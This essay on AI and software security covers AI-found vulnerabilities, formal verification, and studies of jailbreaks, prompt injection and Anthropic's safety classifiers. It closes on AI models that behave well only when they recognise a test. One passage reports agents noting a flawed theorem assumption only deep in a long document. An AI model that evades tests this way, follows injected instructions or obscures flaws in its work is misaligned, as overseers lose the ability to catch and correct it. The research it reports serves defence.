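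Many such devices are in use. Schneier is especially worried about internet-connected cars, cameras and refrigerators, and about the old software that runs power grids and chemical plants. Much of it has no security team, and some of it can't be patched. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations in general with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

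Access to AI is also unequal, which can help either side. Companies can restrict their strongest models to selected defenders, who can then search for flaws first, but this advantage may not last long. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were 6 to 10 months behind the strongest models on hacking tasks, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its later tests found a narrower gap, though they don't show whether open models will match the large advances of spring 2026. A big software company can make good use of a few months' lead, but a hospital or volunteer project may not have used the stronger model at all by the time attackers get something similar.

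### Schneier's assessment

Since 2018, Schneier has expected a dangerous period followed by an advantage for defenders, but his view of how dangerous that period will be has varied. In October 2025 he endorsed a forecast by the security researcher Daniel Miessler that attackers would be ahead for three to five years (*Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, 2025). Defenders would then overtake them, because AI could use everything an organisation knows about its own systems. About a week later, Schneier, Adkins and Evron warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that AI threatened to tip the balance completely towards attackers.

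By April 2026, Schneier thought that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depended on the age of the software. He expects new software to favour defenders, because developers can find and fix flaws before release. Old software favours attackers wherever its owners can find flaws but can't reliably patch them. Attackers can also use one discovery against many targets, while fixing a shared flaw may require several vendors to cooperate. Defenders could offset this advantage by sharing the cost of searching for flaws.

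Schneier says this assessment could change depending on how many flaws remain, how subtle they are, and how quickly AI can produce reliable patches and users can install them. The experience of curl and of Anthropic's open-source programme suggests that patching is still slow, at least where volunteers do the work. Schneier also doesn't know whether AI will learn to write secure code, how well it can find flaws without the source code, or whether anyone can stop attackers from manipulating the defenders' AI systems. He expects that if software became almost free of vulnerabilities, attackers would turn to deceiving people and stealing passwords.

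### Attacks and tests in late 2026

On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC warned that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in attacks within months. He said AI could find weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, though it had not invented new ways to attack. Software makers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting those vulnerabilities.

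Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them.

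So most of these attackers needed only weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed, such as a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This supports the sceptics' emphasis on slow repair more than Anderson's picture of an attacker who finds a flaw nobody else knows about. However, the NCSC knows only about attacks it detects or victims report, and an attacker with a valuable zero-day would try to avoid both. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

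A result that AISI published on 1 December makes the NCSC's reassurance about good practice look weaker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which was better protected than the one Mythos Preview sometimes took over in April and had no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

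GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But the conditions favoured the model, because AISI had switched off its safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start.

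The test had no defenders, so it can't show which side gains more from such models. At $50 a run, many companies could afford to have a model attack their own networks and then fix what it finds. An attacker with the same model couldn't use the routes they had closed. The November attackers mostly had weaker models. If open models catch up with GPT-6.2 Astra as quickly as they have before, organisations may have only months to do this. The NCSC responded on the day of AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the NCSC advised organisations to reassess their resilience now.

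## What proof and safer design can do that searching cannot

A company that has an AI model attack its own network can close the routes the model finds, but it has to search again whenever the network changes or a better model appears. Developers can sometimes avoid repeated searches by changing a design so that a class of flaws can't occur. Mozilla, for example, froze Firefox's JavaScript prototypes, which defeated every later attempt by AI models to escape the sandbox by modifying them.

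Searching finds the easiest flaws first, and each tenfold increase in effort clears only one more band of difficulty. A design that rules out a class of flaws removes even the hardest ones in that class without anyone having to find them.

### Memory-safe languages

The best-measured change of this kind is the move to memory-safe programming languages. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, let a program read or write memory at whatever address it calculates, even if the address is wrong. Heartbleed, in which OpenSSL read past the end of a message, was this type of error, as were the use-after-free flaws in Firefox and curl.

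Rust, a newer language, prevents both. A Rust program checks each position in a list against the list's length and stops if the position is out of range. Rust's compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use the memory after its owner has released it.

Google writes a growing share of Android's new code in Rust. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown) and to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported for Google in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20 percent in 2025.

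Google concentrated on using safe languages for new code and did not try to rewrite all the old C and C++. This works because recent changes introduce so many of the bugs. In the earlier model of repair, a safe language lowers *a*, the number of flaws that developers add each month, so the same repair work gradually reduces the stock of flaws.

Vander Stoep puts the historical density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android's C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines. In roughly five million lines of Rust, Google had found one, or 0.2 per million. People have had longer to search the older code, and one flaw is a tiny sample. But even if Google had found only 1% of the flaws in its Rust code, the density would be 20 per million, a fiftieth of the figure for C and C++.

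The single flaw was a buffer overflow in a library that decodes images, and Google fixed it before release. Rust allows such errors because programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe", which permits some operations that the compiler can't check. About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If this code had as many vulnerabilities per line as ordinary C, it would contain about 200.

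Rust also seems to reduce the work of reviewing. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size, and many of the engineers wrote in both languages, although teams may have chosen Rust for easier projects.

Most existing software will not benefit soon from memory-safe languages such as Rust. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel had over 90,000 lines of Rust in August 2026, about 0.2 percent of the total. Memory safety also does not prevent every kind of flaw. A Rust program can still contain an SQL injection or accept a negative number of holidays, and more than 80 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety flaws.

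For old code, searching may be the only practical option. Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, argued in talks in 2024 and 2025 that even experienced programmers can't write secure code in unsafe languages, and he thought failure was inevitable. By October 2026 he saw AI vulnerability scanning as a way out. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) writes that there is "zero hope" of maintaining quality software without it. He wants GNOME to stop depending on projects that refuse AI-generated vulnerability reports, although he accepts that even good reports can overwhelm volunteers. His evidence is the number of bugs that scans have found in GNOME's best-maintained projects. Those bugs are a good reason to scan, but developers will have to continue scanning as long as they add C code.

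### How formal verification works

A programming language can rule out only mistakes that would be errors in any program. To rule out errors specific to one program, engineers can use formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which states exactly what the program should and should not do.

Consider a program that moves an amount x from a sender with balance A to a recipient with balance B. Its specification has two requirements for a sender who starts with at least zero:

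- The transfer leaves the total of the two balances unchanged.
- The sender's balance never falls below zero.

The program subtracts x from the sender's balance, A, and adds it to the receiver's balance, B, if x ≤ A, and otherwise does nothing. If x ≤ A, the new total is (A − x) + (B + x) = A + B, and A − x is at least zero. If x > A, nothing changes. This proves that the program preserves the total and never makes the sender's balance negative, for every possible balance and amount, which no finite number of tests could establish.

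For real programs, people write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small program inside it, the checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how unreliable they are.

Suppose the sender enters −50. This is less than A, so the program adds 50 to the sender's balance and takes 50 from the recipient. The total is unchanged and the sender's balance is above zero. Any customer can empty another customer's account, yet the program provably meets its specification. Requiring x to be positive would close this gap, but the specification would still allow a stranger to order a transfer out of somebody else's account. The checker can't detect either omission, because it only compares the program with the specification.

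### The seL4 kernel and what it still takes on trust

In 2009 a research team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only the most essential functions in the kernel and runs drivers and file systems as separate programs. This separation limits the damage a fault can do, but researchers have still found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built on microkernels, according to Heiser (2026) in *seL4*. seL4's small size also made a full proof feasible. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that the proof took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines, for about 10,000 lines of C. The simplest version of the specification has about 3,000 lines.

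The theorem is that the C code behaves as the specification requires. If the proof's assumptions are true, the code therefore has no buffer overflows and none of several other common programming errors, according to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*.

Flaws could remain in those assumptions. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that about 600 lines of assembly code are correct, according to the research group Trustworthy Systems. It also depends on the code that starts the machine and manages its caches. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that devices able to write directly to memory must be absent or work correctly, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel. A later proof that programs can't leak information to one another does not cover timing channels, as NICTA (2013) noted, so a program might still reveal a secret through how long an operation takes.

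Researchers can shorten the list of assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. An automatic tool now verifies the compiled kernel directly, at least at moderate levels of optimisation, so users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler.

### Testing a verified compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provided a good test of whether proof removes flaws in practice. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the others, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. The method would miss a mistake that all the compilers made, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated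 compilers produce the same wrong answer.

Three years of testing with Csmith produced more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Csmith found both kinds of error in the commercial compilers within a few hours.

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of it translates programs correctly. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in a part that nobody had verified. In two other cases, CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the developers' specification of the processor had omitted the limit. The next tool to process CompCert's output caught the error. Csmith also caused a few crashes.

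CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of the unverified part. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing the new version and found no case where it produced wrong code. Of the 79 bugs they had found in the compiler GCC, 49 were in the optimising stage, where they found none in CompCert. Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, recursion or fractional numbers, so it left some of the compiler untested. Still, this is a direct comparison using the same search, which found far fewer bugs in the verified code.

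A much more recent test had a similar result. AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a data compression library. A central theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for files under one gigabyte. Two functions that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so the library needs other theorems too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude and 16 fuzzers attacked the library with more than 105 million inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a buffer overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, which every such proof assumes is correct. They also crashed the library's unverified archive reader with a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes.

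### How far AI has lowered the cost

Until recently, AI could do only part of the work of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Proverbot9001, a 2020 system, proved 19.4 percent of 501 theorems from CompCert, and that COPRA, a 2024 system, proved 48.3 percent of a subset of 118. In 2026, AI agents wrote the proofs for entire systems.

| System | Code | Proof | Effort |
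|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | about 10,000 lines | over 100,000 lines | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million lines | two researchers with AI agents, 102 days |
| SafeJIT | about 6,500 lines | 485,000 lines | one researcher with AI agents, four weeks |

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that the AI subscriptions for verifying it cost less than $3,000, plus the rent of some computers. If both had worked on nothing else, the project would have taken a little over half a person-year. The comparison with seL4 is rough, because the seL4 team also had to build many of its own tools. But the xv6 theorem covers several processors working at once and sudden power failures, and it applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

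The project exposed 11 bugs in a system that students had studied for years. It also dealt with an old weakness of verification, which is that any change to a program can break its proof. The researchers updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the median update took agents 35 minutes.

SafeJIT is a small JavaScript engine written at Microsoft Research. Such engines translate a web page's code into machine code as the page runs. Writing the engine in a memory-safe language such as Rust wouldn't guarantee that the machine code it generates is safe. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, proved that the engine never crashes, whatever program it receives, although it might still compute a wrong answer. He typed about 180 AI prompts, 68 of which just praised the work and asked the AI to continue.

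All three systems are tiny compared with the Linux kernel, which has 40 million lines. If the money and labor needed grew in proportion to size, verifying Linux at xv6's rate would take about $18 million in AI subscriptions and more than 3,000 person-years of guidance. Ebner's project needed far less guidance than xv6, so the amount of guidance required may fall quickly. But larger programs have more interacting parts, and somebody would have to write specifications for thousands of drivers.

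### Proofs of the wrong thing

As proofs become easier to produce, it becomes more important to check what they prove. In SafeJIT, the AI agent that wrote the proof also wrote the description of the computer that the proof relied on. The description omitted that a processor may keep running old instructions after a program has replaced them. It also assumed that the operating system would never place data above a certain address. The engine had a flaw related to each of these errors, but the checker accepted the proof. Ebner then asked an agent based on a different AI model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found both within minutes. After he corrected the description, the proof failed at the faulty code.

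Kaashoek and Zeldovich almost accepted a worthless theorem. It appeared to show that xv6's files survive a crash, but it assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. Their agents had recorded the problem in one item of a long document, which the two hadn't read in full. The researchers learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

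The researchers later proved a proper version. The main theorem restricts what xv6 may print after a user types certain commands, but a machine that never printed anything would also satisfy it, so they ran xv6 to confirm that it does print.

People can at least concentrate on the theorem's statement. The meaning of the main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and the official model of the processor, so nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of proof. Similarly, Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when Claude verified a cryptographic protocol, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review.

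### Saxe's argument

In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) gives two main reasons for thinking these problems set a permanent limit. People never write everything they want into programs and their specifications, and modern programs are parts of systems spread across organisations that don't share their code with one another. He accepts that cheap superintelligence could find and fix many memory errors with little human help, because recognising them doesn't require knowing what the program is for.

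His example of a harder flaw involves a database of medical records. The hospital's rule allows only doctors who are US citizens to see the records, but the program also admits nurse practitioners who are US citizens. If nobody has written the rule down, a reviewer can't tell that the program breaks it.

Another hospital could run the same code and want nurse practitioners to have access. The code would then be flawed in one hospital and correct in the other, so no reviewer, however intelligent, could tell from the code alone whether it was flawed. An AI would have to read the hospital's policies or ask somebody, and the hospital might not have decided who should have access.

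It is less clear how many serious vulnerabilities depend on facts that an AI couldn't guess or look up, and Saxe gives no estimate. Some requirements hold almost everywhere, such as not letting website visitors run their own commands on the server. A capable AI could also guess that a bank doesn't want customers to transfer negative amounts.

Writing a specification can also reveal what people want. In xv6, a program can end process n with the command kill(n), and no process has the number zero. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich specified the command, they discovered that kill(0) would end some unrelated process as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's safety rules, but they saw that nobody would want it, so they changed the code. AI could point out many such oddities, though a person may still have to say which ones are wrong.

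To illustrate the problem of divided systems, Saxe imagines a program proven to run any safe file without exposing secrets. The program downloads its files from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those sites, the files may no longer be safe, and the proof, though still valid, no longer protects anyone.

Better design can remove some of this dependence. The program could check each file itself and reject any that it couldn't show to be safe. The xv6 theorem shows that the kernel is protected from any program a user runs, including a malicious one, and SafeJIT's theorem covers any JavaScript that a website sends. Neither theorem requires anyone to see the outsiders' code, because the researchers assumed it would be as harmful as possible.

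That approach fails when a program needs a true answer from outside. If the hospital's database relies on another organisation to say whether someone is a doctor, a proof can guarantee that a false answer won't crash the database, but not that the answer is true or that a partner who receives the records will keep them private. Saxe is therefore right that nobody can prove such a system secure as a whole, but its owners can prove useful things about their own part.

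He adds that attackers don't always need a bug. Verifying the software would not stop a self-spreading program that persuaded people to hand over their passwords, then used their accounts to buy computing power and copy itself.

Intelligence applied to design and proof can avoid some of the diminishing returns of searching. Once a theorem covers every input, a cleverer attacker gains nothing by trying more inputs and has to look for a false assumption or a missing requirement. AI can help defenders look for those too, as it did in SafeJIT. But only the hospital can decide whether its nurse practitioners should see the records, and specifying exactly what an AI system should do requires many more such decisions.

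## Whether more capable AI models are harder to fool

Nobody can specify exactly what an AI system should refuse to do, so developers often use another AI model to enforce the rules. That model may filter users' requests, monitor an agent's actions or judge whether an answer is harmful. An attacker who can fool it can get past one of the system's controls. The claim that intelligence makes systems robust therefore holds only if more capable models are harder to fool.

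Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses its input to make it fail. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them.

Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. This rate is meaningful only alongside the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, hours or computing, because most defences fail more often under a longer attack. How often the defence blocks harmless requests also matters, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack but make the model unusable.

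### Average ability and the worst case

If a filter stops 99 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. The same formula gives the number of reviewers needed to find a flaw, but here repetition helps the attacker. Once he finds an input that works, he can often use it again. A filter's security therefore depends on the worst input an attacker can find with the time and money he has, not on its average error rate over the inputs people usually send.

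A model with a high average score can still be unreliable, even when nobody is trying to fool it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Given several tries, they could solve at least one question in every group, so they mostly had the ability but didn't always use it.

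Small error rates compound quickly. A model that makes random mistakes on 3 percent of questions will answer four in a row correctly 89 percent of the time, but 100 in a row only 5 percent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But attackers also look for inputs that cause failures, so this kind of selection is relevant to security. The results also partly support the claim that intelligence makes systems robust, because the best models were far more consistent than the weakest. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent, although all 12 scored at least 98.5 percent when one success was enough.

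### Larger models

In July 2024 the research organisation FAR AI published *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), which gave early results from what it believed was the first systematic study of robustness across language models of different sizes. The study found only a weak tendency for larger models to be more robust. Random differences in training could affect robustness more than a doubling of size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

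The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), covered models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained most of them for simple sorting tasks, such as recognising spam. An automatic attack then added a few tokens to each text to make the model misclassify it. The researchers counted only texts that the model had classified correctly before the attack, to measure robustness rather than general ability.

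On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20 percent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, model size made no apparent difference.

Size helped more reliably when the researchers also used adversarial training, which teaches a model from successful attacks. Ordinary training adjusts a model f to make its average error small:

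E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer and L measures the error. Adversarial training instead tries to minimise

E[max L(f(t(x)), y)]

where the maximum is over every change t that an attacker might make to the input without changing the correct answer. Nobody can list all these changes, so in practice developers attack the model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat.

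Five rounds of this reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 percent to below 20 percent, and further rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing in total, because each round used more.

The training protected models less well against unfamiliar attacks. The larger models kept most of their robustness when the added text moved from the end of a message to a point nine-tenths of the way through, but no model resisted the attack reliably when the text moved to the beginning. In the early version of the study, training on a weak attack seemed to protect only larger models against a stronger one, but in the final version smaller models gained more protection.

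Howe and colleagues also compared how much attackers and defenders gain from extra computing. They measured how much computing an attacker needs, A, to keep a 2 percent success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training, D. For each size of model, the relationship was roughly

A ∝ D^s

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. Attackers therefore gained more than defenders from the same proportional increase at every size studied. But larger models were more expensive to attack after a given amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually cost more than defending it.

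This extrapolates from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The comparison also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while this attacker has to repeat the work for each message. And the strongest attack used the model's internal calculations, which outsiders can't see in a closed model.

Attacking a larger model can take more computing even when the model is no harder to fool. The total computing is the number of attempts multiplied by the computing each one takes, and larger models take more computing to run. In one of the two model families that Howe and colleagues tested, attackers needed similar numbers of attempts against models of different sizes. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that attacks on larger models took more computing, but that jailbreaks did not necessarily become correspondingly less successful. Protection that comes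 only from this extra computing will weaken as computing gets cheaper.

### Longer reasoning

The best early evidence that intelligence itself makes a model more robust came from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They varied how much computing the models used for these steps, but did not train the models on the attacks or warn them what to expect.

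In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker had written to make the model answer 42. In another, the model had to find a fact on a web page that contained misleading instructions. The attack success rate fell towards zero in many of the tests as the models reasoned for longer. This was unusual in a field where, the researcher Nicholas Carlini said in 2024, people "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

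Longer reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. For example, a rule against helping with cheating may not make clear how much general information about cheating a model can give. Attackers often found wordings that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules, and further reasoning did not stop them. Human graders also struggled to agree on such cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but can't repair a law full of loopholes. Saxe's hospital would have the same problem if it had not decided who should see its records.

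*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, but only if attackers can't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, plausibly because each extra step is another chance to reveal something forbidden. If each step had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, 100 steps would have about a 10 percent chance and 1,000 steps a 63 percent chance.

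*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that a model's size doesn't explain the difference. Even light training on attacked examples, known as adversarial training, made the extra reasoning help more. Longer reasoning therefore seems to work best alongside adversarial training and is a poor substitute for it.

Reasoning is also less useful when a model has misread its input. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. An AI monitor that watches a computer screen could have the same weakness.

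### Many attackers against many models

Public competitions test models against people who adapt their attacks, as real attackers do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to misbehave in every way the organisers had targeted.

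The organisers then collected strong attacks from the competition and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100 percent. More capable models were somewhat more robust on average, but there were many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to fool. Longer reasoning made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to fool and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

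*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a later competition with stronger models. In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models without knowing which one they were attacking. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did something harmful and its reply hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

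Across all the models, ability correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and with so few models this could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at rates of 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

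At these rates, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance of fooling Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 for Opus 4.5. But the scenarios differed in difficulty, just as flaws do. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, nobody fooled Opus 4.5, so repeated attempts would have been much more likely to succeed in some scenarios than in others.

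The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the competition. Within a single bug bounty programme, by contrast, discoveries slow down as researchers run out of bugs they can find. Participants in the competition could reuse a successful attack with small changes, and nobody was repairing the models in the meantime.

A few skilled attackers also had a disproportionate effect. One participant wrote a set of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked against each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, whereas none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. This is further evidence that models share weaknesses, and that a less robust model often fails to stop an attack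 that has fooled a more robust one.

Newer models may be harder to fool. When the researchers replayed successful attacks from the competition, 45 percent worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But nobody designed these attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The researchers recommend limiting what an agent can do and separating untrusted text from the agent's instructions, so that fooling the model is not enough to cause harm.

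### Anthropic's public tests of a safeguard

Anthropic has invited many people to attack its constitutional classifiers, which are AI filters that check what users ask Claude and what Claude answers. Claude generates training examples for the filters from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Participants in the tests looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all of a set of forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

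Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype and found no universal jailbreak, although Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. In that test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. It held for five days, but then four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

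The second version wasn't necessarily weaker. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44 percent chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The public test also made attacks easier than they would be in practice, because participants received automatic feedback on their answers and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests by paid attackers on the original design and three newer ones. A flaw counted as serious if a single method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

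| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that checks them together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | none in the paid programme |
| The same, with checks of Claude's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | none |

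The three newer designs together had eight serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. It is much less clear that the last design is better than the two before it, because at a rate of 0.009 flaws per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would reveal one flaw or none almost half the time. The tests also used different question sets and payments.

The improvement over the original design may come partly from more capable filters. The first of the newer designs used a larger model to check Claude's answers, which raised the safeguard's cost by about 50 percent. But this design also let the filter read each answer alongside the question, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence and how much from better information.

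The last design adds a probe, a simple detector that reads Claude's internal calculations as it writes. Anthropic found that the probe and the separate classifier catch different things, so combining them works better than either alone. The system adds only about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Raymond's argument for variety seems to apply to filters too, even when one is very simple.

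The paid attackers were not the most capable ones. In half a million attempts, they found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic later relied on safeguards to release Claude Fable 5, which is good enough at hacking to do serious damage if misused. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

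Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 1 July it was returning with a new classifier, after a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic already knew about this attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block new ones. But Anthropic can repair the safeguard for every user at once, because it runs the model on computers it controls. The maintainers of curl or OpenSSL can't do this, and neither can the developer of an open-weight model, who can't make anyone install a fix.

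## Whether an overseer can keep up with a more capable AI

Anthropic's classifiers guard against people misusing a model. An overseer may also have to catch a model that does harm without being asked. Experience with bugs is a poor guide here, because a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and because the model improves along with its overseer.

A software bug behaves the same whether or not anyone is looking for it. Servers with the Heartbleed flaw, for example, leaked memory to researchers and criminals alike. An AI model might behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of real tasks, recognises 95 percent of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Each test then has a 0.05 percent chance of exposing the problem, and 1,000 tests have a 39 percent chance. Those 1,000 tests would almost certainly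 expose the problem if the model recognised none of them, but no number of tests would be enough if it recognised them all.

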